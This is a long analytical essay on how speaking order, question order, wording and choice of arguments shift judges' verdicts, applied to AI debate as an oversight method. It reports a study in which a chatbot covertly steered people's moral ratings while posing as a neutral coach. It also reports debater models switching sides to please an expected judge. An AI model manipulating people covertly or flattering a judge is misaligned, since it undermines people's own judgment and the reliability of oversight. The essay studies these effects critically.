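On the usual view of probability, reporting a belief only reveals what a person already thinks, so it should not affect what they conclude later. White and colleagues predicted the bias from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not its physics. In their model, giving an answer changes the person's state of mind. Someone who leans towards guilt and then says "guilty" moves fully into that view, and the next piece of evidence acts on this changed state. The belief-adjustment model can also produce the bias, but only for some strengths of argument. In that model, an interim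 rating makes someone who would have judged all the evidence at the end judge it step by step. Both models broadly fit the survey results, so the results do not show why the bias occurs.

If the organisers of the charter debate polled the panel after the supporter's opening speech, even if only to keep everyone attentive, the poll could help the opponent, who speaks next. A similar process might have contributed to the harsher second verdicts in the shipwreck experiments.

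Asking the judge one interim question might strengthen the reply, but polling after every speech might preserve the judge's first impression. In a 2016 experiment on a hypothetical crime, Yearsley and Pothos found that people who gave more intermediate judgments were less likely to change their initial belief about the suspect. In 2001, Carlson and Russo found that mock jurors with a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence in its favour. Neither experiment involved a debate over values, so it would be rash to base a polling schedule on either.

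The students in the classroom follow-up returned three weeks later and rated the same cases with small changes, such as different names. The order effect reappeared, but the interim rating no longer had any detectable influence. Many students recognised the cases and all had judged them before, so the contrast between rating evidence and only reading it was less clear. The interim-judgment bias may therefore matter most when people judge a question for the first time, as most members of a citizens' panel would.

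### Speaking second in an AI debate

The last speaker in a debate may benefit from more than recency, because she can answer what the other side has just said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared formats with and without this advantage. They used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four language models took turns as debaters, with three speeches of about 200 words on each side. The only judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

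In the sequential format, the second debater read the first debater's latest speech before writing its own, and also spoke last. In the simultaneous format, both debaters wrote each speech after seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge then received the simultaneous speeches in both orders, so that neither side gained from being placed first or second.

Carro and colleagues report that the second debater had a marked advantage in sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, so the second debater would have won about 145 if position made no difference. The second debater won significantly more in five of the six pairings. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 per cent of the debates overall and its greater strength may have hidden any effect of position.

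Part of this advantage may have come from the positions the debaters were defending. The opener chose its side, and the second debater had to take the other one. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its usual answer, and it often switched sides to please that judge. However, the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character. If it tended to share the debaters' usual answers, the opener had often picked the side that was harder to defend and left the easier one to its opponent. Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model opening, but that model also chose its own side, so the rerun does not rule out this explanation. They separately found that models argued more persuasively for the answers they usually gave, which makes it more plausible.

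The second debater could also respond to the opener's speech, which the opener had written without seeing the reply. The sequential format therefore mixes the effect of order with a difference in content. The Polish study separates the two better because its participants read the same two halves in one order or the other.

The order of the speeches did not decide most verdicts. In the simultaneous debates, where the arrangement of the speeches was balanced, about 85 per cent of the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same answer, even though different models argued for it. In sequential debates, 86 per cent did. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs caused much of this consistency. They also list the lack of human judges as a limitation. Speaking last might sway people more than it swayed Claude 3.5 Haiku if their prior views are weaker, and less if they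 are stronger.

### One debate as evidence about the others

Order effects of this kind bear on a central claim about debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell draw the possible debates about a holiday destination as a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater might say next. An actual debate follows one path through the tree. They claim that when good debaters choose the path, the result is evidence that the other paths would not have changed the outcome.

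The argument depends on debate being a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game is finite, the players take turns, and nothing is hidden or left to chance, then it has a value, which is the result when both sides play as well as they can. In the holiday example, Red (for Alaska) raises the passport problem and still loses to Blue (for Bali). If Red is good at predicting which objections will succeed, it would have chosen a winning one had there been any, so its defeat is evidence that its other objections would have failed too. Irving and Askell accept that this inference is weaker if debaters are bad at predicting which debates they can win.

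The value of a debate game, meaning its result under optimal play, is defined for fixed rules, including who speaks first. In both holiday debates that Irving and Askell write out, Red opens and Blue makes the last reply. If Blue opened, the debate would have a different game tree, and skilled play in one tree is not by itself evidence about the value of the other.

The charter example shows how the two values can differ. Suppose each debater gives one speech, chooses among several arguments, and plays perfectly, and the best argument on each side has strength 0.6. If the supporter opens, her best argument leaves the panel member at 0.32 after the reply, and any weaker argument leaves the panel member lower still, so the opponent wins. If the opponent opens, the supporter wins at 0.68. Someone who watched only the debate that the supporter opened could correctly conclude that she had no winning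 argument in that debate, but not that the clause would also have failed if the opponent had opened.

A skilled opening speaker could answer the likely objection in advance, and she would win if she reduced its strength from 0.6 to below 0.375. But an equally skilled opponent could do the same when opening. If the judge is undecided and equally sensitive to both sides, and the debaters and their arguments are equally strong, swapping the speaking order reverses the verdict on the clause. If answering in advance works, the opener wins both times, so the verdicts are still opposite. They agree only if the debate ends in an exact tie.

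Real debates are rarely so evenly balanced, and the effects in the Polish study were smaller than in this example. We can roughly estimate how often order would change a verdict by assuming that the belief-adjustment model holds, that the two halves of each case had equal effects, and that a belief above 0.5 means a verdict in favour. The gap for each group then implies a range of starting beliefs within which the speaking order would decide the verdict. We calculated the ranges in the table from the model; the study did not measure them.

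| Group | Gap between orders | Starting beliefs for which order decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 0.08 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Prosecutors | 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Judges | 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Laypeople | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.86 |

On these assumptions, order would change the verdict of anyone near the middle, and of most laypeople unless they started with a firm view. The true ranges are probably narrower for people who judge only at the end, because interim ratings increased the measured gaps. Outside the range, Irving and Askell's inference still holds if the speaking order changes, because the verdict would be the same in both trees. A single debate is therefore better evidence about the paths not taken when the judge started with a clear leaning or one side had a much stronger case. If she started undecided and the arguments were close, the result may depend on who spoke last.

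Their claim would also hold across speaking orders if judges updated their beliefs by the standard rules of probability, which make order irrelevant unless it carries information. Judges come close to this on some questions, such as the holiday one, which a single fact about passports settles. But such a fact can't be relied on to prevent order effects, because the amphetamine case also had one that should have settled the matter and still produced the largest order effect of the six.

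If designers fixed the speaking order, for instance by always letting the critic of a proposal speak last, every well-played debate about the charter would have the same result for a given judge. But if she was undecided, that result would partly reflect the order the designers chose. Having the debaters write simultaneously avoids choosing a first speaker, but a human judge still has to read one speech before the other.

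## Why the first considerations raised can settle later ones

A judge reading the first speech in a debate also thinks of her own reasons, and the speech may affect which ones come to mind. The belief-adjustment model leaves this out because it takes the arguments as given and starts from a belief the judge already holds. On many questions of value, she may have no such belief until somebody asks her.

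### Preferences made on the spot

Economists have usually assumed that people have a complete ranking of their options, and that asking what they prefer reveals part of it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. Following Payne, Bettman and Johnson, he argues that people do not read their preferences off a "master list" but build them on the spot, using methods that vary with the task. People can simply remember a lifelong dislike of liquorice, but Slovic's claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments.

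The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people give opposite answers to two equivalent questions. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one test in a Las Vegas casino with 25-cent chips. The safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds.

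Reversals also occur when lives are at stake. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues, 41 per cent chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for choosing clean air are nobler than those for choosing a computer.

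A proposal about values could produce the same split. The panel member might endorse a clause that gives future people equal weight, but if asked what the living should give up for them, she might name a figure that implies they have very little weight. Neither answer is obviously her true preference. Her answer plainly depends on how she is asked, though whether an answer she made up on the spot can still represent her views is a philosophical question.

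### How early reasons crowd out later ones

Query theory, which Eric Johnson and other psychologists developed, describes one way people might construct a preference. A person who has to value something breaks the task into smaller questions, or queries, such as "why would I want this?" and "why would I not?", and searches her memory for answers to one at a time. Recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall, which memory researchers call output interference. The first query therefore produces more reasons than it would have if it had come second, and her valuation follows the balance of reasons she finds. Which query comes first depends on the situation, especially on what she already has.

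In 2007 Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested query theory on the endowment effect. In the usual experiment, people who have just been given a coffee mug want at least twice as much money to give it up as other people think it is worth. The standard explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Query theory attributes the gap to the order in which people think of reasons. An owner starts with reasons to keep the mug, while someone without a mug starts with reasons to prefer the money.

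Participants wrote down their thoughts as they decided, and the researchers scored the order from −1, when every thought that lowered the mug's value came first, to 1, when every thought that raised it came first. Owners scored 0.62 and non-owners 0.26, so both groups tended to begin with the mug's good points, owners more strongly. The scores alone do not prove much, since people who like a mug may think of its good points first.

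The researchers therefore controlled the order, asking owners to begin with reasons for giving the mug up and non-owners to begin with reasons for wanting it. This reversal made the endowment effect disappear. Changing the order of queries could also create a similar price gap between people who owned nothing. This is much better evidence that the order of thoughts affects the price, although pricing a mug is very different from judging a moral principle.

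If the theory holds for values, a debater could gain by asking the panel member a question early. Suppose the supporter of the clause opens with "what could justify ignoring someone because of when they are born?" and lets her think. By the time the opponent speaks, she may find it harder to recall her own reasons against the clause. The opponent can supply some of them, which is an advantage of debate over thinking alone. But he cannot supply what only she knows, such as what it was like to care for her father while the local clinic was short of money. Considerations like this are among the best reasons to have a human judge, and no debater would notice that they were missing.

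### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Some experiments suggest that people who construct their preferences often make their later answers fit whatever they said first. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes six such experiments. In one, 55 business students looked at six products worth about $70 on average. They said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew they might really have to buy something at these prices. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products.

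| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet each row of the table makes sense by itself. In every row, students would pay more for the rare wine than for the average one, and over 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

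Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a student whose number ends in 25. She has no exact price in mind, but anything from $5 to $30 seems acceptable for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She happens to agree to pay $25 for the average wine. She then treats that answer as a precedent, so the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her. Someone who saw only her answers would think they came from settled tastes.

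The number might have worked as a hint about the market price. To rule this out, the researchers had 132 people set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise over headphones, which has no market. After everyone heard a sample, the researchers asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine later trials, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups sensibly asked more for longer noises, and their prices showed no sign of converging.

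In another experiment, order alone made a large difference. Ninety students priced noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, half starting with the shortest and half with the longest. Their first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for the shortest noise and $5.16 for the longest. Each group then asked for more as the noises got longer or less as they got shorter. As a result, those who started with the shortest asked for an average of $16.49 for all three noises, compared with $10.82 for those who started with the longest.

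A further experiment compared the influence of the first number people saw with that of later ones. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three numbers. Students who had started at 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45. The first number had more influence than the latest, whereas the Polish readers of criminal cases gave more weight to what they had read last. This may be because the second half of a case file adds evidence and a later number does not.

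Bidding in groups did not remove the effect of the arbitrary starting figure either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups, the bids within each group drew closer together. But for the longest noise, groups that had started from 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents, while groups that had started from a dollar bid an average of $2.11. Different opening questions could therefore be one reason why two similar citizens' panels converge on opposite verdicts.

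The experiments were small and used students and others at a single university, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Students' social security numbers also did not affect how they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was but not how to turn that into money. A judge may likewise be sure that poisoning villagers is worse than taxing them but unsure how much weight a person born in 2500 should get. If so, an arbitrary starting point is more likely to affect clauses that set weights than clauses that rank one harm above another.

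One way to check an endorsement is to ask the judge twenty related questions and see whether her answers fit together. These experiments suggest that such a check can catch carelessness but not the influence of an arbitrary starting point. In the study of 132 people, the computer tested each price by asking whether the person would accept five cents less or five cents more, and pointed out any contradiction. The first number still affected people's prices, because a price based on it can pass that test.

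### Splitting a question into parts

An AI system could also help the panel member by splitting the clause into sub-questions, which she answers one at a time. Each is easier to think about than the whole clause. But some answers logically commit her to others, so the order of the questions can matter even if her memory is perfect and nobody mentions a number.

In List's model of path dependence, a person has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She takes the propositions one by one and follows her disposition unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted. In that case, she overrules her disposition and accepts what her earlier answers imply. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule.

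Let P be the claim that future people count equally, and Q the claim that we owe them large sacrifices. Suppose the panel member leans towards P and towards "if P, then Q", but leans against Q. Any two of these views can be true together, but all three cannot.

| Settled first, in either order | What she must then conclude | Final set of views |
|---|---|---|
| P; if P, then Q | We owe them large sacrifices | P; if P, then Q; Q |
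| P; not Q | Counting equally does not commit us to large sacrifices | P; not (if P, then Q); not Q |
| If P, then Q; not Q | Future people do not count equally | not P; if P, then Q; not Q |

Each set is consistent, follows from valid reasoning, and keeps two of her three original views. She gives up whichever view she reaches last. Four of the six possible orders end with her endorsing the clause, and two end with her rejecting it. The four endorsements also differ, because only two come with large sacrifices.

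List's example of a single person works the same way. Someone believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom would rule out compulsory national service. He also believes that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. He concludes that national service is unjustified if he begins with freedom, but justified if he begins with crime.

List proves that a person's dispositions can lead to both a proposition and its negation, depending on the order, if and only if those dispositions are jointly inconsistent with respect to that proposition. Changing the order therefore cannot reverse a consistent judge's conclusion, but she may still show the weaker form of path dependence if her views have gaps. Suppose she accepts that future people count equally, and that if they do, we must make large sacrifices, but she has no view yet on whether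 we must make them. She leaves that question open if it comes first, but answers yes if it comes after the other two.

List leaves open the empirical question of how often people hold inconsistent dispositions. Such inconsistency is probably common on contested moral questions. The clause is hard to decide partly because all three views in the example are attractive.

Gold and List built an account of framing on this model, and it also covers cases where only the method of asking changes. The Las Vegas reversals might fit this account if naming a price and making a choice lead people to consider different things first.

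In List's model, whoever sets the order needs enough information about the person's dispositions, and enough computing power to find the right path, to steer the outcome. A human chairman would usually lack both, but an AI system that had read the panel member's earlier answers might have them. The system could also steer her by accident, since it has to put the sub-questions in some order.

#### When a panel answers question by question

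A group can be path-dependent even if every member is consistent, as List emphasises in the published version of the model (2004). For example, a panel of three people, A, B and C, might hold these views on the clause.

| Member | P | If P, then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each panel member's views are consistent, but the majority view is the inconsistent set from the earlier example. If the panel votes on one question at a time and sticks to its earlier decisions, the order of the votes determines which part of the majority view it gives up. List proves that no voting rule can always avoid this if it treats members equally, allows them any consistent views, and decides every question.

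The panel could avoid inconsistency by giving up the last requirement. If it accepted a claim only when more than two thirds of its members agreed, then for any three accepted claims, at least one member would hold all three. The three claims would be consistent because that member's views are. But this panel would accept nothing, because each majority view is held by exactly two of the three members.

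Path dependence also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose the panel votes on P (that future people count equally), then on the conditional, then on Q. If everyone votes honestly on the first two, the panel is committed to large sacrifices, which B and C both oppose. If B cares most about avoiding them, B can vote against P despite believing it. P then fails, and the panel is free to reject the sacrifices. The recorded vote would be a majority against P, even though a majority believed it.

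### Going back to earlier answers

The order of questions still matters when judges can revise their earlier answers. If the panel member learns that her answers commit her to large sacrifices, she may decide that one of them was wrong. List mentions a rival rule, priority to the present, under which a person keeps her newest disposition and revises what she accepted before. If the clause comes last, she is certain to endorse it under this rule, whereas she was certain to reject it under the other. Someone who knows which rule she follows can still choose the order to get the answer they want.

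Order stops mattering if she compares all three views at the end and gives up the one she is least sure of. If she is least sure of the link between equal weight and large sacrifices, she will drop it on every path. For this to work, she has to notice the conflict and feel free to reconsider her answers, and her confidence in each view must not depend on the path.

A panel member can easily notice a conflict among three propositions, but it is hard to notice one among forty, when it may involve answers she gave over two hours. Even simple conflicts can persist. In their early studies of gambles, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept their reversed preferences even though the experimenters could exploit those preferences to take their money repeatedly. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted in their experiments. Later experimenters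 did eliminate the reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A panel member has none of these by default, but an AI system could at least give her feedback by telling her which of her answers cannot all be true.

Horne, Powell and Hummel found that people sometimes revise a principle after a single conflicting case, but Carlson and Russo's mock jurors interpreted later evidence to fit their first verdict. This may be because a striking case makes a conflict hard to miss, while ambiguous evidence can be read as support for an existing view.

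Whether the judge feels free to go back depends partly on how the organisers run the process. List thinks that earlier decisions are most likely to bind later ones where the law demands respect for precedent, or where a reversal would damage credibility or be too burdensome. A panel that published its answer to each sub-question as it went along could face the last two pressures. A person answering privately on a screen that allowed changes to earlier answers would face hardly any pressure.

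Earlier answers may also deserve to constrain later ones if they concern something more fundamental. Some philosophers would say that ethics starts from equal concern for all persons, and that we must accept whatever sacrifices follow. Others would say that if the sacrifices are unreasonable, that is evidence against the principle. An AI system that put the principle first and held the judge to it would be taking a side in that dispute.

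The requirement about confidence is the hardest to meet. List's model holds the judge's dispositions fixed, but the work on constructed preferences suggests that they can change. If she spent the first half-hour thinking of reasons that future people matter, she may be surer of the clause when she compares her three views than if she had started with the sacrifices. She would then give up a different view on each path, and each time it would be the one she was least sure of.

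## How wording and the choice of true considerations shift moral judgments

Even a judge who reweighed all the considerations at the end would have heard each of them in somebody's words, and wording can change a judgment. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. The first group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The second group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D, but 72 per cent of the first group chose A and only 22 per cent of the second group chose C.

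Psychologists call this valence framing, because one version describes the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. Some critics doubt that the two versions convey the same information. "200 people will be saved" might leave open that others will survive too, and an official who talks about saving people may seem to be recommending the plan, so readers who pick up such hints are less confused than they appear. In an AI debate, however, the hint would come from a system trained to win, so the judge would have little reason to rely on it.

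### How many verdicts a change of wording reverses

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The scenarios concerned harm, fairness, honesty and other moral matters, and each had two versions that were worded differently but had the same expected outcome. In experiments where different people saw the two versions, the wording shifted the average judgment by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), a measure of how much individuals' judgments differ. The estimate fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for journals being more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

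An effect of 0.22 matters more on a close question than on a lopsided one. Suppose people's attitudes to a clause follow a bell curve, and each person approves if their attitude is above some threshold. If 95 per cent approve under the more favourable wording, about 92 per cent approve under the other. But if 54 per cent approve under the favourable wording, only about 45 per cent approve under the other, and a panel voting by majority would probably reverse its decision.

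In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) argued that most moral judgments stay the same when the framing changes. She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. She says a frame determines a belief if the person would have formed a conflicting belief if only the frame had been different. This is close to the definition of path dependence for order and wording, so her estimate is directly relevant to how often a judge's verdict would change.

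In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling, and the buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger's case came first, 88 per cent of participants judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend, compared with 66 per cent when the friend's case came first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one percentage from the other and concludes that there is a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a given person's judgment. That is well below 45 per cent, a chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is high enough to make a belief unjustified.

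The subtraction gives only the minimum number of people who could have changed their judgment. In the car example, that is 22 in 100, if everyone who changed moved in the same direction. But the percentages would be the same if 34 people moved one way and 12 the other, in which case 46 in 100 changed. Some of those extra changes would be response noise, but still, at most 78 per cent of judgments stayed the same. McDonald and colleagues, who summarise her overall finding as about 80 per cent unchanged, also object that her method hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment.

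A more direct test is to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such tests can underestimate the effect, since a person who recognises the question may repeat her earlier answer to look consistent.

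The philosopher Joshua May has likewise argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and add that framing would be a problem even if he were right. For example, it could change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself, which *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) treats as a problem in its own right for moral philosophy. In a debate, a judge who still approves of a proposal but has become less sure of it may change her mind at the next objection.

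An average of 80 per cent is also weak evidence that judgments on any particular question are reliable. By Demaree-Cotton's subtraction, the wording of the disease problem determined at least half of the choices. Wording may have even more influence on unfamiliar questions. If people construct preferences when asked for them, as Slovic argued, someone who has never thought about the claims of people born in 2500 has no earlier answer to rely on.

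Demaree-Cotton also considers a case where 90 out of 100 people approve of an action under one wording and 20 approve under another, and the wording moves everyone in the same direction. The 10 who disapprove under the first wording would disapprove under either, but 70 of the 90 who approve do so only because of the wording. In everyday life people rarely know which way the wording is pushing them, so she assigns everyone the average risk, 70 per cent, that their judgment depends on it. The organisers of a panel do know how they worded a clause. If they worded it to attract approval and the panel still rejects it, the rejection is better evidence of the panel's views than an endorsement would have been.

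### Arguing from duties or from consequences

Debaters choose which true things to say as well as how to word them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system consistently draws on one kind of moral reason. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, meaning moral rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The other reasoned from consequences and favoured whatever would do the most good overall.

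In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with it, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and then gave their own verdicts. Two weeks after the discussions, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

A simple count of verdicts would be hard to interpret, because someone who approves of a harmful act may care a great deal about the outcome or may just not mind people being hurt. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so duties and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it, so both approaches reject it. The method gives each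 person two scores:

consequence score = share of acts rejected when both approaches reject them − share rejected when the approaches conflict

duty score = share rejected when the approaches conflict ÷ (1 − consequence score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both approaches condemn, and four of the ten on which they conflict, has a consequence score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a duty score of 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so this person cares about both. A callous person who rejects only two of the first ten acts and one of the second ten scores about 0.1 on each measure. The duty score can't be calculated for anyone who follows consequences in all 20 dilemmas, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The researchers excluded one participant for this reason.

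The table shows the average scores, which the researchers standardised so that zero is the average over all three sessions.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Consequence | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequence | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their duty scores and d = 0.98 in their consequence scores. Two weeks later, more than half of each difference remained (d = 0.53 and d = 0.73).

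Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, though that would not settle whether the new views were truly their own. Memory may be a simpler explanation for part of it. Participants discussed and later judged the same 20 dilemmas, so they may have remembered their verdicts, or the chatbot's points about those particular stories, without becoming more duty-minded in general. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit memory's influence, but a new set of dilemmas would have been a better test. The first experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, so it provides clearer evidence that the two groups moved apart than of how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

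A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duty chatbot had higher duty scores (d = 0.77) and lower consequence scores (d = −0.75). Those who talked to the consequence chatbot had higher consequence scores (d = 0.67) and similar duty scores.

Participants then said how likely they were to vote for 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had discussed none of these as policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the duty chatbot raised duty scores, which in turn lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the consequence chatbot. They think this is because duty-minded people try to avoid taking part in a wrong, and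 voting for a new policy feels more like taking part than keeping the old one.

These estimates assume that the change in duty scores caused the change in votes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the scores, so something else about the conversations could have influenced both. If the explanation is right, though, a judge who has just discussed several cases about breaking moral rules could become more reluctant to approve new proposals, even ones unrelated to those cases.

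The experiment bears on path dependence because neither chatbot needed to say anything false. Philosophers have defended both duty-based and consequence-based ethics for centuries, and a reasonable person could advise a friend from either view. Similar people who heard different arguable reasons about the same cases reached different verdicts, which is the content grade of path dependence. To count as honest in the sense used for the charter debate, each chatbot would also have to tell people that it was arguing from only one view.

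The size of the gap is a poor guide to how much the judgments of a panel that hears both sides would shift. Each participant heard only one kind of reason across 20 conversations, whereas two fair debates about the charter would share many considerations.

### A chatbot with a hidden direction

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, used a dishonest chatbot, so its evidence is of a different kind, though it can sometimes look similar. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and in four of the eight rounds they discussed the event. In those four rounds, the chatbot had instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, while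 acting as a neutral ethics coach and never revealing which way it was pushing.

Of the people who returned for the follow-up, the chatbot had pushed 26 in both directions. When it pushed them to judge more strictly, their ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and were at 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed them to be more lenient, their ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. In the other four rounds, the chatbot discussed harmless topics, such as whether people prefer cats or dogs, and average ratings stayed at 5.4. Participants found both kinds of conversation equally convincing and liked the chatbot equally in both, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that people did not notice the influence.

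The design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly noise, so people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, as they would have tended to move anyway. The steady average of 5.4 in the other rounds does not rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out.

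Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the ratings from the harmless conversations into high and low. Neither half had moved detectably straight after the conversation, so regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings had fallen without any persuasion, while ratings that the chatbot had already pushed down stayed about the same. The difference between the two had therefore narrowed, which casts doubt on the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but comparing the follow-up ratings with people's original ones overstates how much.

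Even the immediate effect may have another cause. Spending five minutes thinking about the event might by itself have made extreme ratings more moderate, and people who talked about cats and dogs did not do this. A fairer comparison would have used a chatbot that discussed the event without pushing in either direction. To leave room for movement both ways, the researchers also chose events that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so firmer moral views might have moved less.

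When people's ratings changed, their views of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not consistently change too. A judge who comes to see an act as less wrong may not want to treat it differently, so changing her opinion of a proposal's moral premises may not change her willingness to approve the proposal as much.

### What makes an AI's arguments persuasive

A critique written for the panel would probably not conceal its direction, since everyone would know that its job is to find faults. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They asked 130 people in Japan, 74 of them aged 65 or over, to judge the switch and footbridge cases, then showed each person a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to their answer. Everyone who had given the same answer to a case saw the same text, which argued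 from five perspectives without emotional appeals. After reading it aloud, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment of the switch case and 37 per cent reversed their judgment of the footbridge case.

| Case | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% reversed | 39% reversed |
| Footbridge | 32% reversed | 41% reversed |

The age groups did not differ significantly in how often they reversed their judgments (p = .08), although older people moved further along the scale on the switch case. Older participants who reversed on the footbridge case scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots did not predict who would reverse. People who had found their first judgment difficult were more likely to reverse in both cases, and those who had been less confident were more likely to reverse in the switch case.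 This fits the idea that the choice of arguments matters most on close questions.

The study had no group that judged each case twice without seeing an argument in between. Some people would have changed their answer by chance, and others may have felt pressure to change it because an experimenter reminded them of it before showing them an argument against it. The figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many people the argument itself persuaded. They are still some evidence of a problem with any procedure in which an AI critic always opposes the judge's first answer. Two equally unsure people could give different first answers by chance, and each would then hear only the case against their own answer.

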